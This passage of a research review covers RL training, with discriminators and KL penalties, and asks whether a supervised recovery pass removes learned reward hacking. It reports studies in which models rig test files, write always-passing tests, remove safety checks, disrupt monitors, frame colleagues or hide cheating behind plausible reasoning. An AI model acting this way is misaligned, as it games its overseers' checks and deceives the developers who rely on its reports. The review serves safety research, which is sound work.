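When Rita and colleagues matched only the demonstrations' preference score, the summaries were still more than three times too long. They became short only when length was added as a second score to match. Most of the excess was there before training, so the experiment is better evidence of how to impose a length than of how to prevent RL from changing it. The judge also rated the summaries from every RL run as more natural than the demonstrations, so there was no visible loss of fluency to prevent.

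The damage was clearer in a model trained to write positive film reviews. Without a KL penalty, RL pushed the classifier's reward close to its maximum and the judge's naturalness score close to zero. The demonstration reward avoided this and produced more reliably positive reviews than SFT, with similar naturalness. A well-chosen KL penalty also worked, scoring 0.94 for task success and 0.73 for naturalness, but Rita and colleagues had to search for the right strength. The main advantage of the demonstration reward is that it needs less tuning.

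### A discriminator as the second reward

A reward model stays fixed while the policy learns to exploit it. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, add a reward that changes along with the policy. They train a second model, the discriminator, to tell reference outputs from the policy's outputs. The policy earns

$$r(x,y)=\mathbf{1}[y\text{ is correct}]\times D(\phi(y),x),$$

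where D is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that the output came from the reference data, and φ selects the part or description of the output that the discriminator receives. A wrong output earns nothing, however human it looks.

If a feature z has probability ρ(z) in the reference data and π(z) in the policy's outputs, the best possible discriminator gives

$$D(z)=\frac{\rho(z)}{\rho(z)+\pi(z)}.$$

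In one experiment, ordinary RL gave more than half of a model's stories an ominous tone, compared with 10% of human stories. Suppose the discriminator saw only the tone. If half of the model's stories were ominous, an ominous story would get a reward of 0.1/(0.1 + 0.5), or 0.17, and any other story 0.9/(0.9 + 0.5), or 0.64. The policy could then nearly quadruple its reward by choosing another tone. Once its share of ominous stories fell to 10%, both kinds would get 0.5, and changing the tone would no longer raise the reward. An SFT loss would still push the policy towards the exact words of each reference story at that point.

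Damani and colleagues tested the method on three tasks:

- **Bug fixing:** the model learned from 22,000 faulty programs with human corrections. The share of its fixes that passed all tests rose from 50% to 65%, about as much as with ordinary RL. Ordinary RL tended to rewrite whole programs despite an instruction not to, while the new method kept the edits about as small as human ones.
- **Stories:** with 25,000 human stories as reference data, the share of comparisons that the model won against human stories rose from 2% to 22%, according to a language-model judge. Ordinary RL won slightly more often, but its stories were less varied and less like human ones.
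- **Arithmetic with a faulty checker:** the model could earn the reward by altering the test file. True accuracy rose from 20% to 60%, and about 1% of outputs cheated. The 15,000 reference examples came from OpenAI's o4-mini rather than from people, and a tenth of them cheated.

The last two tasks included a comparison with the usual sequence of SFT followed by RL, at KL penalty strengths of 0, 0.001 and 0.01. In the arithmetic task, the cheating rate stayed above 96% at every strength. In the story task, the strongest penalty preserved some human features but limited the gain in win rate, and the stories were still less like human ones than those produced with the discriminator.

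In the story experiment, one epoch of SFT on the human stories, about 98 updates, made an instruction-following model lose coherence and get stuck in repetitive loops. A recovery pass on human-written reference data could therefore harm fluency, although this model had not been through RL first.

### Chords for a live melody

Wu, Brade and colleagues (2025) used a discriminator for music in *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction* (ICLR 2026). Their model plays chords to accompany a melody as a musician performs it, without knowing which notes come next. A reward for fitting the melody encourages safe, repetitive chords, so they add, with equal weight, a reward from a discriminator that compares the model's chord sequences with those in a collection of pop and folk songs.

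In the table, "harmony" is the share of time that the melody note belongs to the chord, and "variety" estimates the number of distinct chord patterns.

| Model | Harmony | Variety |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.368 | 29.5 |
| RL without the discriminator | 0.476 | 20.8 |
| RL with the discriminator | 0.497 | 26.6 |
| Original songs | 0.727 | 27.9 |

The discriminator restored about two thirds of the variety that RL had removed, without worsening harmony. The gain held up over three training runs. Twelve experienced musicians also gave the new model higher average ratings than the SFT model and an earlier RL system. Its lead over the earlier system was statistically significant for speed of adaptation and for the musicians' sense of control. The earlier system was trained on less data and lacked another term that encourages variety, so the ratings do not isolate the discriminator's effect.

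Reference examples alone did not protect the format. The full reward also included rule-based penalties, including one for invalid output. When Wu and colleagues removed all the penalties but kept the discriminator, the model learned to produce malformed chord sequences that still earned reward. Restoring only the penalty for invalid output fixed this. Where a program can check a template, an explicit rule may be more reliable than a discriminator that has learned to judge resemblance to reference examples.

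### Tuning and the cost of a wrong setting

Keeping reference data in the RL loss adds settings to the most compute-intensive stage of training, and trying a new value usually means repeating the run. In the music study, doubling the discriminator's weight lowered harmony from 0.497 to 0.456 without increasing variety. With a recovery pass, a developer can save one RL checkpoint and try several learning rates or datasets on it. In the Thai study, each trial would have been far smaller than another RL run.

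Damani and colleagues multiply their two rewards partly to avoid choosing a weight. But a discriminator that learns too fast gives every output a low score, leaving the policy little to learn from. To limit this, they train the discriminator alone for 20 steps, mix old outputs into its training data, and pause its updates when its accuracy reaches 80%. These measures reduced the instability in their experiments but did not eliminate it. Wu and colleagues update their discriminator only when it has begun to misclassify the policy's outputs.

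The discriminator's input is just as important. When given whole stories, the discriminator relied heavily on their length, and the length of the policy's stories swung widely during training. Summaries of plot, style and tone gave steadier training and a higher reward. To correct length, a developer would have to either include it in the discriminator's input and accept some risk of these swings, or control it with a separate reward.

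### When the damage becomes visible

A discriminator can react to damage while RL is still running. In the arithmetic task, cheating began to spread around step 30 but soon fell to almost nothing, probably because the discriminator had learned to recognise it. A developer who relies on a later recovery pass has to notice such a change some other way or discover it when RL ends.

If reference data in the loss keeps the text fluent, the developer also cannot tell how much damage the reward would have done without it, unless they do another RL run. With a recovery pass, the developer can measure the damage directly in the checkpoint from before the pass.

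A mixed run can produce good form early and lose it later, as the sudden collapse of supervised self-play showed. The task reward may not reveal this loss, since ROUGE rose in the summarisation experiment while readability collapsed. Both approaches need separate checks of form during RL.

### What the reference data stop RL from finding

An SFT loss penalises departures from the reference wording while the model is still exploring, including those that would improve the output. In the summarisation experiment, the same method lost 61% of the ROUGE-L gain on one dataset and 6% on the other, which suggests that the size of this effect varies widely. Some of the lost gain may have come from broken sentences that were not worth keeping.

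Rita and colleagues' objective sets a firmer limit because it penalises any output that scores better than the demonstration. This suits a reward whose high scores are unreliable, but it would be a poor choice when RL is meant to surpass the people or models who wrote the demonstrations.

A discriminator constrains only the features present in its input. In the bug-fixing task, it received the corrected program without the reasoning behind it, so the model could develop its own way of finding bugs as long as the final edit looked human. Multiplying the rewards also lets a large gain in correctness offset a less human style. A model with 60% correct outputs and an average discriminator score of 0.5 on them gets an average reward of 0.30, while one with 80% correct and an average score of 0.4 gets 0.32.

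Su and colleagues chose to repair the model after RL because strict length control during RL had led to much lower meaning scores for their Thai titles. Leaving RL unrestricted helps only if the later supervised pass preserves what the model has learned, and in competition mathematics most of the gain from RL disappeared.

The available data can also determine which method is usable. Rita and colleagues' method requires a demonstration for every RL input, so it could not have used the 100,000 untranslated Chinese texts in the Thai study. A mixed loss could have taken its SFT examples from the 10,000 translated pairs and its RL inputs from the untranslated texts. A discriminator that receives only the output, like the one for chords, could have been trained on the 10,000 titles in those pairs.

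### The missing comparison with equal data

None of these five studies ran a supervised pass after RL, so none compares keeping reference data in the loss with a later recovery pass on equal data. Su and colleagues compared four versions of RL before their recovery pass, but none included a supervised loss. The closest comparison is from Damani and colleagues, who tested their method against SFT followed by RL. Both methods used the same demonstrations, but the supervised stage came before RL and so could not repair the damage RL caused.

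A fair test would start both methods from the same cold-start model, give them the same reward, RL inputs and reference examples, and control how often each example appears. If a mixed run on the Thai task used one reference title for every RL input, it would go through the 10,000 titles 20 times, while the recovery pass used each title once. The mixed model might then write better titles only because it had more supervised training.

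## Whether repairing the visible output removes learned reward hacking

A recovery pass changes how a model writes but does not fix the flaw in the reward. Reward hacking means exploiting such a flaw to score well without doing the intended task. Readers can see the exploit when it is length, as with the Thai titles. But a coding model can cheat by replacing the tests that should check its program and still give a fluent, well-formatted answer.

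Most evidence on whether a short supervised pass removes learned misbehaviour comes from research on emergent misalignment. In this phenomenon, a model trained on one narrow kind of bad output, such as insecure code, starts to behave badly in many other ways, such as recommending crimes. Nearly all of these experiments used SFT to cause the misalignment, so their results apply to RL checkpoints only by analogy.

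### Well-formed answers from models that cheat

*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) counted an answer from an RL-trained coding model as hacking only if its solution was wrong and it also defined its own test function that always passed. With the system prompt used in training, 49.8% of answers met this definition. In *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (2026), a three-billion-parameter Qwen model had a true accuracy on mathematics problems of 48.4% when trained on clean prompts and 5.7% when the training prompts contained a loophole.

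Rewarding good form does not prevent reward hacking. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, trained open models on programming problems with exploitable tests. The reward gave a weight of 4 to passing the tests and 1 to using the correct reasoning format. In one setting, the prompt described the exploits and asked the model not to use them, but all four models still learned to hack at most of the KL penalty strengths tested.

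The penalty may even have made the cheating harder to see. With β = 0.02, a 32-billion-parameter Olmo model more often reasoned as if it were solving the problem and then cheated, whereas with no penalty it mentioned the hack more reliably in its reasoning. The finding is tentative, but it is a reason not to treat readable, sensible reasoning as a sign that hacking has stopped.

### Reversal in 35 updates

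The best-known evidence that repair is easy comes from OpenAI. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) used SFT to train GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. They then asked it 44 questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. A grading model counted an answer as misaligned if it showed malicious intent or promoted illegal or unethical acts.

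To repair the model, they ran SFT on correct answers for 35 updates in batches of four. That is about 140 examples, although the paper gives 120 in one place and 200 in another. After training on secure code, 0.1% of answers were misaligned, which was a single ambiguous case. After training on correct health advice, 0.5% were misaligned.

Recovery was slower on a wider set of 179 prompts. Every kind of misbehaviour became less common, but some were still above their normal level after 180 updates.

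The health advice is the closer parallel to a format pass, because it was unrelated to the original fault. It nearly eliminated the broad misbehaviour, but left the model more likely to write insecure code than the one repaired with secure code. Wang and colleagues suggest that examples from the original domain reverse the damage, while examples from elsewhere mainly stop it from spreading. A pass that teaches a model to close its tags or shorten its sentences would act like the health advice on any hack that its examples do not address.

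They also examined a version of o3-mini, a reasoning model, that had learned to hack unit tests during RL and did so about 80% of the time by the end. It scored 0% on the 44 questions, so it would have passed the main test without any repair. But it was more likely than a model trained under a stricter grader to give confident answers that would have required tools it did not have, and to remove safety checks that got in the way of a goal. Wang and colleagues report no supervised repair of this model, and they caution that light fine-tuning may not work on other kinds of misbehaviour.

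### A general disposition

Training on health advice can repair a model damaged by training on insecure code. One explanation is that the insecure code changed a general disposition, which ordinary good examples of any kind can change back.

Wang and colleagues found evidence for this inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into directions, many of which have a recognisable meaning. One direction, which they call the "toxic persona", is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it to the activity of a normal GPT-4o caused misalignment, and subtracting it from damaged models suppressed misalignment.

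*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) obtained similar results with smaller open models. After training on bad medical advice, Gemma 2 gave misaligned answers 27.50% of the time. Adjusting its activity along a single direction linked to polite expressions of uncertainty cut this to 1.25%. In a Qwen model, a similar adjustment along a direction linked to safety warnings cut the rate from 20.74% to 2.50%. Models trained on bad security advice were harder to correct. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* suggests that the effects of narrow training spread because, although models can learn the bad behaviour for one domain only, the general version is more stable and more efficient.

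If a few directions control the misbehaviour, a short supervised pass could stop it even on inputs unlike the training examples. But the repair with health advice did not return the toxic-persona direction to its normal level, even though the test scores looked almost normal.

### A change only on familiar inputs

Alternatively, the pass may teach good behaviour on inputs like its own examples and leave the old behaviour in place elsewhere. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Conditional misalignment* by training GPT-4o on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful chat. They then asked the model eight ordinary questions, with and without a system prompt that asked for the answer as a Python string.

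After training on all 10,000 chat examples, the model gave almost no misaligned answers to the plain questions. With the Python prompt, 0.41% of its answers were misaligned, about ten times the rate for the plain questions, while GPT-4o without this training scored zero. Three training runs with 100 answers to each of eight questions give 2,400 answers, so the difference is roughly ten misaligned answers against one. The effect is small, and most of it came from two questions, but Dubiński and colleagues found the same pattern with a different set of benign examples and with DeepSeek-V3.1.

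Mixing the chat examples into the insecure code hid far more than it removed:

| Training of GPT-4o | Plain questions | With the Python prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture with 20% insecure code | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| Mixture with 90% insecure code | below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 chat examples | near zero | 0.41% |

If the first stage used the standard 6,000 insecure examples, insecure code made up 37.5% of the sequential training. A mixture in that proportion should score between the two mixtures in the table, which would be more than fifty times the sequential model's score. This ratio is rough because the total amount of training may differ, but it suggests that a pass at the end works better than mixing in good examples throughout, at least when SFT on bad examples causes the damage.

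In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic found that models that had learned through RL to cheat on coding tasks also misbehaved on unrelated tests. Dubiński and colleagues report that one of these models remained misaligned in some contexts after RL from human feedback (RLHF). That repair used RL rather than SFT, but it was similarly incomplete.

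Golechha and colleagues tried to reproduce the Anthropic result with open models, and their scores depend heavily on the choice of test. The table covers four runs in which the models first trained on synthetic documents describing the hacks and then learned to hack in RL. It gives the percentage of misaligned answers on two sets of questions and on two tests of whether the model would disrupt a monitor or frame a colleague.

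| Model and run | Questions from earlier work | Questions about alignment | Disrupts a monitor | Frames a colleague |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, first | 2.5 | 5.5 | 4.0 | 65.0 |
| Olmo 7B, second | 3.5 | 7.5 | 10.0 | 39.0 |
| Olmo 32B, first | 2.1 | 1.5 | 9.0 | 25.0 |
| Olmo 32B, second | 2.7 | 1.5 | 15.0 | 15.0 |

A developer who ran only the questions in the first column would see four similar models with a minor problem. Not all of the misbehaviour comes from hacking, since the smaller model also became slightly more misaligned in a comparison run with the exploits disabled.

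Reward hacking can also stay narrow. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes models that learned to hack often but did not become broadly misaligned. Their hacking carried over mainly to tasks like those in training. A repair that targets a general disposition would have little to change in such a model.

The two explanations are compatible if they apply to different parts of the damage. The broad misbehaviour seems to depend on a general disposition that a few dozen updates can suppress. The specific habit, whether writing insecure code or rigging a test, seems to depend more on the input and to last longer. The habit matters more for a recovery pass because it is what the model learned from the reward.

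### Answer length as a false sign of repair

In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) used SFT to train a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on bad financial advice, then good, then bad again. The repair looked strong at first, because about 40 good examples removed most of the misalignment and the model stayed well behaved when training on bad advice resumed.

But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When Rao and colleagues rewrote them to a similar length, the model lost its resistance to being misaligned again. They conclude that the length difference also explained most of the apparent speed of the repair. The study covers one model and eight questions, but the same problem could affect any recovery pass, because these passes are often meant to change the length of the output.

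Suppose a model has learned a hack that appears only in long answers, and a supervised pass halves the length of its answers. The hacking rate falls, but the hack may return when a user asks for a detailed answer. A fair test would compare answers of similar length before and after the pass, or prompt the recovered model to write at the old length.

### Reference data that contain the hack

*IR$^3$* (2026) proposes SFT as one of four ways to repair a model that learned to hack through RLHF. It first estimates which parts of the model's reward reflect real quality and which reflect exploits. The SFT method then samples several answers per prompt and trains on those that score well without relying on the exploits. This is possible because such a model does not hack on every attempt. The method resembles Qwen3's use of filtered answers from the RL checkpoint, but its filter targets hacking.

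Without such a filter, a supervised pass on the model's own answers could reinforce the hack, because a checker that accepts a rigged test during RL will also accept it during rejection sampling. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) built a task that scores passing the tests separately from correct mathematics. Models learned to hack when only 1% of the SFT examples contained hacks, and the behaviour resurfaced in later RL. In a recovery set of 10,000 examples, 1% is 100 examples, which a check of a small sample could miss.

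Examples from other sources avoid this problem but can damage fluency. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4o became mildly incoherent after 5 to 10 updates on ordinary human-written answers, but less so when GPT-4o had first lightly rewritten those answers. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) reports that adding outside safety examples to the training data tended to produce more incoherent answers, so the team also tried using answers from the original model instead.

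Training on benign data can also amplify an existing fault. In an OpenAI version of GPT-4o without safety training, 7% of answers counted as misaligned before any further training. After SFT on harmless human-written data, the rate rose to as much as three times that, in the same few areas. The cause is unknown, and the effect may be specific to that model.

### How little hacking RL needs

A very low hacking rate after a recovery pass is not much protection if RL resumes with the same reward. Let p be the probability that the model hacks on a given problem. In a GRPO group of G outputs, the probability that at least one is a hack is

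$$1-(1-p)^G.$$

Suppose the pass has reduced hacking from 50% to 0.4% of samples. In groups of 64 samples, the size DeepSeekMath used, 23% of groups would still contain at least one hack. If each update covers 16 problems, 98% of updates would include at least one hack.

If the model cannot solve the problem honestly, the hack gets a reward of 1 and the other 63 outputs get 0. The mean is 1/64 and the standard deviation is about 0.124, so the hack has an advantage of about 7.9, compared with 1.41 for the highest-scoring of the four news summaries. GRPO therefore reinforces a rare success especially strongly, and hacking could return within a few updates.

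If the pass had reduced p to 0.001%, only about one update in a hundred would include a hack. A developer would need a very large test to tell these two cases apart. Even if a developer found no hacks in 200 answers, the true rate could be as high as about 1.5%, at the 95% confidence level.

This suggests addressing hacking before or during RL. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* adds a regulariser to RL. The regulariser suppressed hacking under every prompt tested while keeping the gain in accuracy, possibly because the model then sampled fewer hacks for RL to reinforce. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) report describes removing leaked solutions from the training environments and having an agent search for exploits until it could find none.

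Preparation before RL has had mixed results. MacDiarmid and colleagues used inoculation prompting, which presents the hack as acceptable during training so that the model doesn't associate it with malice. Dubiński and colleagues report that this substantially reduced emergent misalignment in Anthropic's production RL. In the SFT experiments that Dubiński's group ran, however, the inoculation prompt later triggered misalignment. After training on its own deliberately wrong trivia answers, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 11.6% of the time when the prompt was present. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) tried to get a similar effect by training a Llama model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented hacking as compatible with good behaviour. This did not prevent misalignment when the model later learned to hack.

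### Testing for relapse

To find out whether a recovery pass has removed a hack, a developer needs to test the recovered model on inputs unlike the recovery data, and then resume RL.

The most informative test inputs resemble the RL tasks but not the recovery examples. The Thai pass used the same kind of news as RL, so its examples covered the situation where the model had learned to pad. A pass on chat answers after RL on coding tasks would cover much less of what the model encountered in RL. Tests of that model should include coding tasks with exploitable checks and ordinary questions in a code-like format.

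If RL resumes with a reward that still favours hacking, even a model that has never hacked can learn to do it. The cold-start model should therefore serve as a control, going through the same supervised pass and then the same RL. If the recovered model reaches a given hacking rate in far fewer updates than the control, the supervised pass did not remove all of the learned hacking. This is plausible because Huang and colleagues found that models with longer exposure to a behaviour relearn it faster, even when their scores were equal before relearning. A further run with the loophole closed would show whether hacking persists when it is no longer rewarded.

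Several repeats would be necessary, because a single relapse, or a single run without one, could be chance. In Golechha and colleagues' experiments, one Olmo run learned to hack and then stopped, and some models forgot hacking and relearned it without any repair.

As of October 2026, there is no known published test of whether reward hacking returns when RL resumes after a supervised pass aimed at format and fluency. Su and colleagues' May paper reports no further RL after recovery. DeepSeek and the Qwen team ran RL after their supervised stages, but they used additional rewards and did not report whether earlier exploits returned. Rao and colleagues' bad-good-bad cycle is the closest test of relapse, but it used SFT throughout. For fluency, the closest evidence is the translation game, where the English deteriorated again after Lu and colleagues stopped their repair cycle.
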